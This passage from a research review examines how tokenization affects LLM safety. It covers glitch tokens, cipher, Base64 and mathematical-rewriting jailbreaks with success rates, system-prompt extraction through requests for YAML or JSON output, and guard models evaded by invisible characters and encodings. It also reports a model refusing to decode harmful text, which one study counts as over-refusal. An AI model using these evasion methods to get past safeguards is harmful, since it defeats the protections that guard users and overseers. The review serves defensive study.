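*U* = fixed/12 − 2 × broken/passed − 0.02 × added/8

"Fixed" is the number of prompts that newly succeed, "broken" the number that newly fail, "passed" the number that succeeded with the original token, and "added" the number of extra tokens. Suppose the original token passed 6 prompts, and a replacement with two extra tokens fixes 5 and breaks 1. The replacement's score is 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005 = 0.079, just above the required 0.05. It must also pass three basic checks and, once selected, four more prompts.

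On average, the method fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens across the ten models and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. The best of three methods that alter the model's internals fixed 70.73%. The final test used the same kinds of task as the search, but with different wording. On the more realistic tasks, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, a substantial gain that still leaves many failures. On the benchmarks, the repair applied to 489 questions and changed whether the answer was correct for only seven of them.

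Some glitch tokens have no replacement because they are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal entries can spell. These make up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen 3.8. The developer also has to rebuild the list of replacements after every change to the model's weights. For the models in the study, rebuilding the list takes up to about two hours on eight GPUs.

### Reports about newer models

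Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, citing one report for each. Only the GPT-5 report gives good evidence of glitch tokens.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) used the embeddings of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, to look for suspicious tokens in GPT-5, which has the same tokenizer. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word. Finke then asked it to translate each of 49 Chinese tokens four times. Many of the tokens were phrases from gambling and adult websites. GPT-5 got 19 of them wrong every time, while Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the phrases themselves were not too hard to translate.

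These tokens had unusually long embeddings, the opposite of what Land and Bartolo use their measure to find. A commenter on Finke's post warned that many things affect an embedding's length and that it proves little without further experiments. The failed translations are better evidence than the lengths.

The citation for GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an endless loop of repeated tokens. An under-trained vocabulary entry is only one of many possible causes of such a loop.

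Under-training probably doesn't explain the strange text reported from Claude Opus 5. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a short message that triggers such text, apparently because the message looks unfinished and the model continues it instead of replying. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports tests of a related effect in about 1,370 calls. Bare Markdown symbols for headings and dividers often caused it, but an HTML tag for a divider did not. A one-line instruction saying that the model was chatting with a user reduced the number of such replies from at least 7 in 12 to none in 24. Markdown symbols are extremely common in training data, so their vocabulary entries are unlikely to be under-trained.

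### How strong the link to unsafe output is

Land and Bartolo warned that under-trained tokens might help people get around a model's safeguards by taking the model outside what it was trained on. Tang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. Each request contained a token picked at random from that model's list of glitch tokens, and another language model judged whether the output was unsafe.

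| Model | Unsafe outputs, original tokens | Unsafe outputs after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |

The repair doesn't alter the text, so the drop must come from the change in tokens. This is the opposite of what Geh and colleagues found, because here the non-canonical tokens brought refusals back. But Tang and colleagues didn't test the same requests without a glitch token, so it is unclear how far glitch tokens raise the rate above its normal level, or whether the repair brings it fully back down. The outputs were also at most 64 tokens long, which is long enough to show whether a model refuses but often too short to contain much harmful detail.

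The results are even less informative about under-trained tokens in the narrow sense. Land and Bartolo confirmed 462 of them in Llama 3 70B, which is about 3% of the number of glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues list for the 3.1 version (15,878). If those counts are comparable, only about 30 of the 1,000 requests contained an under-trained token, yet 173 outputs were unsafe. Most of the effect must then come from tokens that received some training but that the model still handles badly.

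Fixing more glitch tokens does not always make a model safer. GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained component to the model, fixed more of them than GlitchEdit, which changes their embeddings directly. But the average rate of unsafe output was 15.6% with GlitchCleaner and 8.8% with GlitchEdit. Tokens evidently weaken refusals for a different reason than the one that makes them hard to repeat or spell.

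### What 256 bytes would leave

A byte-level model has no subword entries, so it can't have under-trained ones. It processes "SolidGoldMagikarp" as 17 ordinary letters, all of them common in its training data. The name may still be unfamiliar to the model, but no single under-trained embedding represents it.

Many of the failures in Tang and colleagues' broader count would probably become rarer too, since BLT spelled words almost perfectly in the tests described earlier. One of their experiments is weak evidence against this. Replacing each glitch token with single bytes fixed only 48% of cases in Llama and 51% in Qwen, much less than GlitchPatch's replacements did. But those models were rarely trained on words spelled out in single bytes, whereas a byte-level model is trained only on bytes.

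#### Bytes that text never contains

Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8. C0 and C1 could only begin a two-byte version of a character that already has a one-byte encoding, which the standard forbids. The values from F5 to FF would begin characters beyond the end of Unicode's range. Ordinary text therefore never trains these 13 entries, about 5% of a byte-level model's table. Land and Bartolo found the same bytes untrained in many token-based models and recommend F5 to FF as a quick source of reference tokens for their method. Some tokenizers leave out all 13.

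A service can reject these bytes as invalid input, but other under-trained bytes are easier to send. Rumbelow and Watkins' list of anomalous tokens includes 24 control characters, which are invisible single-byte codes from early computing. Land and Bartolo found that in GPT-2 every such character except the line break seems untrained, even the tab. They suspect that OpenAI cleaned the training text in a way that it did not clean users' input.

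All of these characters are valid UTF-8. A byte-level model trained on text cleaned the same way would have the same untrained entries, and a user could reach them by pasting the characters into a prompt. This is an inference from a failure that researchers have already observed in single-byte tokens. A developer could prevent the problem by cleaning prompts the same way as the training data.

A few more byte values are valid but must be very rare. F1 and F2 can only begin characters in ranges that Unicode has not yet assigned. F3 begins some of the invisible variation selectors that researchers have used in attacks.

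Improbable pairs could also persist in another form, because every character outside basic English text is a combination of bytes that mean little by themselves. Moon and colleagues' small model turned every unfamiliar four-byte character into the one emoji it had learned. A byte-level model trains on such combinations much more often, but some would still be rare in its training data.

### Rare and shared rows in BLT

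BLT's hashed tables have 500,000 rows for each sequence length from three to eight bytes, or three million in total, far more than the number of vocabulary entries in any model in this section. We can only infer from the design whether some of these rows behave like glitch tokens.

A row stays untrained if the hash function never assigns it a sequence from the training text. If the text contains *M* different sequences of a given length, and the hash function spreads them evenly at random, the expected share of unused rows is roughly

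unused share = *e*^(−*M*/500,000)

If the training text contains a million different three-byte sequences, about 14% of the rows in the table for those sequences would stay unused, but with five million almost none would. Longer sequences are far more varied, so their tables should have almost no unused rows. Any glitch rows are probably in the three-byte table, and a prompt would reach one only through a sequence that was missing from the training text.

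Even then, the effect should be small. A token-based model represents an under-trained token only by its embedding. In BLT, an under-trained embedding row is one of seven terms in a sum, which always includes the embedding of the byte itself.

Shared rows are probably more common than unused ones. The longer sequences in a rare word may never have occurred in training, so the model looks up rows whose values it learned from unrelated text. Up to six of the seven terms could then be misleading. But the same thing happens during training whenever the model processes a rare word, so it has presumably learned not to depend on these terms too much. An under-trained token is harmful largely because the model has had no such training with it.

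Land and Bartolo's approach would work here with little change. A researcher could count how often training used each row, check whether the neglected rows have unusually short embeddings, and test whether BLT can still repeat text that maps to them. A version of BLT without the tables would have no such rows to check, but it would probably perform worse.

### Old entries in Bolmo

Bolmo is a more direct case because at each byte it still adds Olmo 3's embedding of the longest Olmo 3 token that ends there. If that token is under-trained, typing its text would make Bolmo add the same under-trained embedding at the final byte. The effect on Bolmo's behavior is again an inference.

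If weight decay has shrunk the old embedding almost to zero, adding it barely changes the byte's own embedding. Finke's results suggest that some old embeddings may have a large norm but no useful meaning, and adding one of those could do more damage. Bolmo could still use the preceding bytes, whereas Olmo 3 receives the whole string as one token.

The conversion may also have repaired some entries. In the small vocabulary from the first section, the tokenizer never outputs "lo" for the word *lower*, but Bolmo's method looks up "lo" at the second letter. Bolmo would therefore regularly look up leftover fragments of common words, and the second stage of its training could adjust their entries. That stage would not repair entries for whole strings missing from the new training data, such as an obscure username.

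Olmo 3 and Bolmo are a good pair for testing this. A researcher could find Olmo 3's under-trained tokens with Land and Bartolo's method, then ask instruction-trained versions of both models to repeat the text of those tokens. If Bolmo failed on the same strings, the researcher could set the tokens' old embeddings to zero to see whether those embeddings were responsible.

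## Whether encoded requests depend on the tokenizer

An encoded request gets a harmful answer only if the model can decode it and then doesn't refuse. The tokenizer directly affects decoding, because it determines which symbols the model receives. Its effect on refusals is harder to isolate, because many studies report only how often the requests succeed. A low success rate can mean that the safety training works or that the model can't read the code.

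### How Base64 changes a word

Base64, Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalization, lets programs send any data through channels that accept only ordinary text. It splits the bits of a text into groups of six instead of eight and writes each group as one of 64 characters, so "Cat" becomes "Q2F0".

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters | C, a, t |
| Eight bits for each letter | 01000011 01100001 01110100 |
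| The same bits in groups of six | 010000 110110 000101 110100 |
| The groups as numbers | 16, 54, 5, 52 |
| Base64 characters | Q, 2, F, 0 |

No character in "Q2F0" represents a whole letter of "Cat". The "a" supplies four bits of the "2" and four bits of the "F". The same word can also look quite different depending on its position. A space before "Cat" shifts its bits by eight, which isn't a multiple of six, so the result is "IENhdA==", where the equals signs fill up the last group.

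Most Base64 sequences are too rare to have their own vocabulary entries. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) found in *Broken-Token* that tokenizers split encoded text into many more tokens than ordinary text, and that these tokens are shorter. Token boundaries also don't have to line up with Base64's four-character groups, so one token can contain the end of one group and the start of the next.

A byte-level model would still have to learn how Base64 works. "Cat" is "Q2F0" in Base64, and the model would receive the byte values of those four characters (81, 50, 70 and 48), not those of "Cat" (67, 97 and 116). Learning Base64 might be easier than it is with a tokenizer, though, because each character would always have the same byte value.

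### Decoding depends on training as well as tokens

If unusual tokens were the main obstacle, models should do worst on the codes that produce the most tokens. Two studies allow a rough check. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) measured how many more tokens a text needs after encoding. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, scored how well 2024 models recovered harmless texts, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines exact matches with two similarity measures.

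| Code | How it works | Tokens, compared with plain text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | Moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet | 2.5 times | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet, so that a becomes z | 2.4 times | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Morse | Writes letters as dots and dashes | 6.9 times | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Bacon | Writes each letter as a group of five, using only two symbols | 7.9 times | 0.07 | 0.06 |

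The Caesar and Atbash ciphers both replace one letter with another and need almost the same number of tokens, but GPT-4o could read only the Caesar cipher reliably. Morse code needs nearly as many tokens as Bacon's cipher, and both models read it well. This is probably because Caesar ciphers and Morse code are common in training data and the other two are not. The number of tokens may still contribute to the failure on Bacon's cipher, which is both rare and long. A byte-level model would also have to process a long sequence, because the encoded text has at least five times as many characters as the original.

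Small models may not be able to decode even the best-known codes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 at all, so its resistance to Base64 attacks isn't evidence of how well its safety training works. Neither Llama nor two larger Qwen 2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, could decode ROT13, a Caesar cipher that moves each letter 13 places. The Qwen models gave at least partly harmful answers (a StrongREJECT score above 0.3) to 20.9% and 17.8% of 150 harmful requests in Base64. These rates don't distinguish requests the models refused from requests they failed to decode.

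Larger models have become much better at decoding. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to questions from five biology benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy under the jailbreaks, while the larger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. In transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

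Zhu and colleagues also found that models lost more accuracy when a jailbreak added more tokens to the prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.69 over all jailbreaks and 0.59 among the ciphers alone. This could be because long strings of small tokens are harder to decode. But more elaborate codes also need longer instructions, and the researchers use token count as a measure of complexity, so the correlation can't separate the effect of small tokens from the effect of complexity.

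### Refusing a request after decoding it

Maskey and colleagues tested refusals by asking models only to decode harmless and harmful texts written in the same four codes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced 71% of the harmless texts exactly but only 46% of the harmful instructions. For GPT-4o the figures were 48% and 42%. A text's subject makes little difference to how hard it is to decode, so most of Claude's drop presumably comes from its safety training.

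With the Caesar cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% to 64%, and similarity to the original text fell from 1.00 to 0.70, which fits a mixture of correct answers and outright refusals. With Atbash, exact matches fell almost as far, from 90% to 58%, but similarity stayed at 0.92, so Claude evidently decoded most of each text and got small parts wrong or changed them. Maskey and colleagues consider a refusal to decode a mistake, since the user asked only for decoding, but the result shows that refusals can carry over to text that looks nothing like the examples in ordinary safety training.

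Models can also get better at refusing encoded requests without encoded training examples. Orgad and colleagues used answers to unencoded requests to find the parameters that contribute most to harmful answers, then set them to zero, changing at most about 0.001% of each model's parameters. The share of Base64 requests that got at least a partly harmful answer fell from 20.9% to 2.0% in the smaller Qwen model and from 17.8% to 3.1% in the larger one. The models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, so the method isn't a complete fix. But the tokenizer stayed the same, and the models answered harmful Base64 requests for largely the same reason they answered harmful requests in plain English.

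Reasoning before answering may have a similar effect. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports from small tests that some recent commercial models complied with requests in cipher when their reasoning was switched off, but that with reasoning on, models decode the request into English first and their safety training holds. Once a model has written the request in English, the request is in its normal tokens, and how the tokenizer split the ciphered text matters much less. This may be one reason fixed disguises, including ciphers, almost never worked against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in the large test described earlier.

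That result contrasts with the well-known claim in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) that more capable models are more vulnerable because they can learn harder codes. Huang, Li and Tang used randomly generated codes, which they explained to the model in the prompt. A code of medium difficulty worked best on each model they examined closely. But overall success rates didn't simply rise with capability. On HarmBench, the attack worked for 64.1% of requests on GPT-4o-mini and 59.1% on the stronger GPT-4o.

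### Requests rewritten as mathematics

Some disguises change the ideas used to express a request rather than its characters. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests as problems in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. They tested the rewritten requests on eight models and used another model to judge whether each answer was harmful. On 159 HarmBench requests, the rewritten versions succeeded 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 10.0% for the original wording.

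They also tried three simpler, rule-based methods, which put mathematical notation around or between the words of the request but leave the words readable. These succeeded only 11.0% of the time, an average that covers just four of the eight models. On those four, the rewritten requests averaged 56% and the original ones 8% (calculated from the published results), so the gap is even wider when the same models are compared. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the notation reduced the success rate from 10.7% to between 0% and 3.1%.

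GPT-5 was one of the most resistant models, but far from immune. The table also includes its results on JailbreakBench, another set of 100 harmful requests.

| Form of the request | Average of eight models, HarmBench | GPT-5, HarmBench | GPT-5, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 10.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Set theory | 50.7% | 27.7% | 52.0% |
| Formal logic | 50.1% | 32.1% | 48.0% |
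| Quantum mechanics | 38.0% | 13.2% | 25.0% |

The rewritten requests consist mostly of ordinary words and standard symbols, so broken-up tokens are unlikely to explain their success. Mathematical ability seems to matter more. Vicuna 13B, an older open model with little safety training, had the highest rate of harmful answers to the original requests (22.0%) but was less vulnerable than most of the other models to the rewritten ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its weak mathematical reasoning. If they are right, Vicuna is another example of a model protected by its failure to understand the requests.

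The comparison is limited because the rewritten prompts differ from the rule-based ones in length and structure, and came with different instructions, so the depth of the rewriting may not explain the whole gap. No human checked the judge's decisions. Above all, the rule-based methods are not ciphers, because anyone can still read the words. The study therefore shows that mathematical notation alone achieves little, but it doesn't directly compare Base64 with mathematical rewriting. It supports the view that character codes now matter less only when combined with other tests, in which fixed disguises almost always failed against newer models. Those tests used different models and requests.

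### When only the answer is in code

A third kind of test makes the request in plain English but asks for the answer in a special format. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) applied this to system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. They wrote prompts containing confidential details and kept 46 whose details the models protected when asked for them directly. They then asked for the instructions in various formats. The table shows how often three of the seven models revealed at least part of the protected information.

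| Requested format | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 8.7% | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| ROT13 | 30.4% | 17.4% | 23.9% |
| HTTP header (used by web servers) | 13.0% | 19.6% | 32.6% |
| JSON (a data format) | 23.9% | 37.0% | 67.4% |
| YAML (a format for configuration files) | 95.7% | 60.9% | 89.1% |

YAML keeps the words intact and only changes their arrangement. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the request as a routine formatting job and didn't recognise it as an attempt to obtain secrets. Changing the apparent task worked much better than changing the characters. But HTTP headers also leave words readable and were far less effective, so this can't be the whole explanation.

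Base64 may look weaker here than it is, because it is harder to write. The researchers first checked that each model could produce the format, but a short check doesn't guarantee that the model can encode a whole system prompt. Without any change to the model or its tokenizer, stating the confidentiality rules more explicitly in the system prompt cut the YAML leak rate from 60.9% to 4.3% for Gemini, but only from 95.7% to 63.0% for GPT-4.1-mini.

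### What to expect of byte-level models

As with altered spelling, no direct test appears to exist, so what follows is inference. Mathematical rewriting and changes of task should work about as well on a byte-level model as on a token-based one of similar ability and training, because they disguise the request through the meaning of the text, which is the same in bytes as in tokens.

Decoding a character code, by contrast, requires working on individual letters. The CUTE benchmark tests related skills, and BLT scored about twice as high on it as its token-based counterpart. The benchmark's most relevant task is replacing one letter with another throughout a word, since a Caesar cipher does this to the whole alphabet. Two other studies report results on the same task, and those results differ greatly.

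| Models compared | Replacing letters: byte-level | Replacing letters: token-based | Swapping letters: byte-level | Swapping letters: token-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT and a model with Llama 3's tokenizer | 48.7% | 0.4% | 11.5% | 2.6% |
| AU-Net and a token-based model | 12.3% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Plain byte-level and token-based transformers | 99.5–100% | 17–32% | 99.5–100% | 3–18% |

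The second row comes from *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), which introduced the byte-level model AU-Net. The third comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested their models after fine-tuning on instructions. In *From Bytes to Ideas*, the token-based model spelled out 91.5% of words correctly, close to AU-Net's 97.3%. The token-based model compared with BLT scored only 1.1% on that task, probably because it failed to interpret the format correctly, so BLT's overall lead on CUTE may exaggerate the difference in ability.

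Practice can matter more than the choice of bytes or tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues included CUTE-style exercises in the training data for Bolmo. These made up about 0.04% of the data and used none of the benchmark's own words. Bolmo scored 78.6% on CUTE, while the original Olmo 3 scored 56.9%. Olmo 3 scored 72.9% when it received the same further training but kept its tokenizer. About 16 of the 22 points therefore came with the extra training, and only about 6 with the conversion to bytes. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) reports that nearly all of its small models exceeded 90% after more concentrated practice, although they had trained on only four billion words.

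A byte-level model would probably learn character codes more easily, but it would still need examples of them. BLT's tables of short byte sequences might help with Base64. They include four-byte sequences, so a common group such as "Q2F0" could get an embedding linked to "Cat". BLT's patches might be a disadvantage, because encoded text is hard to predict and the global threshold would split it into many short patches.

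As with misspellings, easier decoding could help either an attacker or a safety-trained model. If a byte-level model the size of Llama 3.1 8B learned to read Base64, it would no longer be protected by failing to understand encoded requests, so its safety training would have to cover them. Easier decoding would make less difference to the strongest models, because they can already decode many ciphers despite their tokenizers.

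The experiment proposed for altered spelling would also work here with an added first step. Researchers could ask both models to decode harmless texts in several codes, then write the harmful requests only in codes that both can read. Any remaining difference in refusals couldn't come from one model failing to understand the request.

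## Filters that depend on tokenization

Many AI services check a prompt with a filter before the main model answers it. Most of these filters are guard models with their own tokenizers, so altered spelling and encodings can break up words for the filter as well as for the main model. Because this splitting produces more tokens, other filters treat an unusually large number of tokens as a warning sign.

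### When the guard reads less than the model

A harmful request gets past a guard model if the guard can't interpret it but the main model can. This can happen when the two models tokenize text differently. For example, one tokenizer may split a misspelled word into familiar tokens while the other breaks it into unfamiliar fragments. Guards are usually much smaller than the models they protect, and small models are worse at deciphering disguised text. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that a text classifier's vulnerability to manipulated input depends partly on its type of tokenizer.

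Meta has tried to fix this in the tokenizer. According to the model card for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a small classifier that looks for attacks in prompts, Meta refined the tokenization to counter inserted spaces and fragmented tokens.

Encoding a request can widen the gap between what the guard recognizes and what the model understands. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, gave two older guards 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plain text and in five encodings. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plain prompts and 66% to 88% of the encoded ones. ShieldGemma, a two-billion-parameter guard from Google, missed 79% of the plain prompts, so encoding could make little difference. It missed 78% to 92% of the encoded ones.

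### Failing to read a request and failing to block it

Miss rates like these don't show why a guard failed. It may not have recovered the meaning of the encoded text, or it may have recovered it internally and still returned the verdict "safe". Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, try to distinguish these failures because they need different remedies. More training on verdicts can help only if the guard already recovers the meaning.

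They tested Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion parameters, and WildGuard, which has seven billion. The prompts were 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, each in plain text and in 19 altered forms. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests each guard blocked. (The figures for plain text follow from other published results.)

| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
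|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 99 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 | 71 |
| Full-width letters (used in East Asian typesetting) | 85 | 0 |
| Combining marks, such as accents | 79 | 25 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Letters in reverse order, or invisible "tag" characters | 0 | 0 |
| Twelve ciphers and codes, including Base64 and Morse | 0–2 | 0 |

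Zhang and colleagues tested whether a guard had read a request by using a probe, a simple classifier like the one Aswal and Jaiswal applied to Llama 3. They trained it on the guard's internal values to separate harmful from harmless plain prompts, then applied it to the altered prompts without further training. A prompt counted as read if it scored higher than 75% of the harmless prompts in the same form. They took the guard's verdict from the same run, so there were four possible results, depending on whether the prompt was read and whether the guard flagged it.

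| | Guard blocks the prompt | Guard allows the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects harmful content | Blocked for its content | Read but allowed |
| Probe detects nothing | Blocked for another reason, such as its odd format | Never read |

#### Controls that removed most of the results

An ordinary significance test suggested that the probe worked on 17 of the 19 forms for Llama Guard and on 12 for WildGuard. Llama Guard probably read none of the harmful requests written in a Caesar cipher, because the general-purpose Llama 3.1 model it is based on couldn't decode that cipher at all. Yet on the probe, Llama Guard seemed to read 77% of those requests, though it blocked none.

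Zhang and colleagues added controls for the ways a probe could succeed without finding any meaning. The table shows how many forms were left after each control.

| Control | What it guards against | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | Chance | 17 | 12 |
| Comparison among prompts of similar length | Guessing from length | 6 | 7 |
| Higher score than on forms the base model can't decode | Reacting to surface features | 4 | 4 |
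| Testing on prompts left out of the probe's training | Recognising a particular prompt | 3 | 4 |
| Comparison with harmless plain text behind the same introduction | A guard that reacts to the introduction | 3 | 3 |

Length mattered because the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and the encodings preserve this difference. The fourth control was needed because the altered prompts were versions of requests the probe had trained on. When Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on half the requests and tested it on the other half, its best score fell from 0.985 to 0.845, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

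The last control tested the effect of the line that preceded each altered request and named its encoding. WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain prompts that had such a line, but only 25 of the harmful ones with combining marks. Its verdicts on prompts with combining marks are therefore weak evidence of how much of the text it could process.

#### What was left

After the control for recognised prompts, only the result for invisible characters held for both guards. Llama Guard read but allowed about 8 of the 100 harmful requests, down from 17 before the control, and WildGuard about 7, down from 23. For look-alike letters, the estimates were 3 and 4, with ranges that include zero. The probe also worked on reversed word order, but this form leaves every word intact and served only as a check.

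Even the surviving result is weak, especially for WildGuard. The probe's threshold is set so that a quarter of harmless prompts count as harmful. WildGuard allowed 29 of the requests with invisible characters, so about 7 would count as read even if the probe couldn't tell them from harmless prompts, and the test found 7. Llama Guard allowed 17, which would give about 4 by chance, half the measured number. Zhang and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, since a probe may miss some requests that the guard did read if those requests weren't in the probe's training data.

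They report that they did not measure why the guards fail on the ciphers. A simple probe at one position can miss information that the guard holds in another form. Still, Llama 3.1 couldn't decode 12 of the 19 forms, and the base model they used for WildGuard couldn't decode 14, so it is more likely that the guards can't read most of the codes.

The guards also don't seem to block text merely for looking odd. In a version of the test that left out the control for recognised prompts, they blocked hardly any prompts without reading them. With that control and a stricter threshold, the number rose to between 7 and 26 per 100, so this conclusion is tentative too.

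A developer can avoid part of the problem without changing the tokenizer. One way is to decode a prompt before the guard reads it. DecipherGuard, a 2025 system that Zhang and colleagues discuss, fixes much of the failure this way. For invisible characters, deleting them first may be enough, although Persian spelling and some emoji need a few of them.

### A filter that reads bytes

Perspective API, a widely used filter that scores how toxic an online comment is, has already dropped the tokenizer. It is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and publishers such as the *New York Times* have used it for moderation. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that takes UTF-8 bytes as input, because models with a fixed vocabulary often fail on misspellings, emoji and deliberately disguised words.

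The model learns its own subwords, but it never has to choose a single way of cutting the text. At each position it summarises blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and gives each block a weight *P*, with the four weights adding up to 1. It then mixes the blocks in those proportions:

mixed(*i*) = Σ *P*(*b*, *i*) × block(*b*, *i*), for block lengths *b* from 1 to 4

Finally, it averages neighbouring positions, which halves the sequence length. A changed letter alters the blocks around it and their weights, but it can't make a word fall outside the vocabulary, because there is no vocabulary.

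#### Results on disguised comments

Lees and colleagues tested the model on English comments after replacing up to half of the letters, chosen at random, with look-alikes or other readable substitutes. They compared a 102-million-parameter byte-level version with the older Perspective model and two larger token-based models. All four did about equally well on unaltered comments. The byte-level version did best at every level of alteration, though its performance also fell.

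They then fine-tuned two of the models on comments with 30% of the letters altered and measured how often each model gave a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. The byte-level model returned to its original level, 86.0%, while the token-based one reached 84.5%, about two points below its result on normal text. Evidently, a token-based filter can also learn to classify disguised comments, though slightly less well.

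This is closer to a safety test than the accuracy benchmarks in earlier sections, because the model had to recognise harmful content with altered spelling. But the alterations were again random, and a classifier's score doesn't measure whether a chatbot would refuse a harmful request.

#### Use and closure

On December 9, 2021, Jigsaw deployed a version with 268 million parameters for ten new languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Czech. It typically returned a result in about 0.2 seconds. The engineers had fewer models to maintain because one covered all ten languages, and without a tokenizer, they no longer had to match each model with its vocabulary. Jigsaw initially kept its old models for English and the other existing languages, so the test on English comments doesn't reflect what English-language publishers were using at the time.

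The service will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a specialised tool and its own new priorities as the reasons, and doesn't mention any problem with byte-level input.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service and finds serious weaknesses unrelated to spelling. For instance, Perspective scored comments without their context and missed implicit hate speech that depends on background knowledge. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering its versions. In one cited test, a later version labelled a net 49% fewer prompts as toxic than an earlier one. This makes it hard to tell from published scores how the change to bytes affected users.

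Hartmann and colleagues have saved the service's scores for 5.9 million texts. Researchers can keep studying those, but after the closure they can't test how the model would score a new misspelling.

### Counting characters per token

Fragmentation can also help a filter, because it is easy to measure. Zychlinski and Kainan propose a filter that needs no model at all, only a tokenizer:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

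The filter flags text that averages fewer characters per token than a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. One example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. The tokenizer splits it into 128 tokens, or 4.79 characters per token, so the filter would pass it. In a Caesar cipher, the passage has the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token, so the filter would flag it.

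Zychlinski and Kainan tested nearly 20,000 English prompts and five altered versions of each: a Caesar cipher, Base64, binary code, reversed text, and text with numbers or symbols in place of letters.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
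| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The last column is inferred from their results for single encodings. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was exactly 99.6% for four of the five encodings, which suggests that the filter caught practically every encoded prompt and that the errors were all ordinary prompts it wrongly flagged. Ordinary prompts made up half of each comparison, so an overall error rate of 0.4% would mean that the filter flagged about 0.8% of them.

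That is a low rate, but encoded prompts are probably rare in practice. If one prompt in a thousand were encoded, then out of a million prompts the filter would catch about 1,000 encoded ones and wrongly flag about 8,000 others. The filter also doesn't detect whether an encoded text is harmful. A flag would make more sense as a reason to check a prompt further than as a reason to block it.

#### Other languages, numbers and code

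The filter has much more trouble with languages such as Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text can also have few characters per token. To handle these, Zychlinski and Kainan also run GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a single character of these scripts into several tokens. If the filter converts each token to text separately, every piece of a split character becomes a replacement mark, so the result is longer than the original. For example, a three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens and yields at least six characters, so the ratio of converted to original length is 2 or more, compared with 1 for English. The filter can use this ratio to recognise such scripts and treat them differently, but Zychlinski and Kainan didn't examine encoded text in them.

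The second tokenizer wouldn't help with a less common language written in Latin letters, because the ratio is also close to 1 there. The vocabulary may have few long entries for such a language, so ordinary sentences could fall below the threshold. This is an inference, but it fits other work on tokenizers. Alqahtani and colleagues write that subword vocabularies serve some languages and subject areas less efficiently than others, and *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) warns that tokenizers may handle regional and other less common forms of a language differently.

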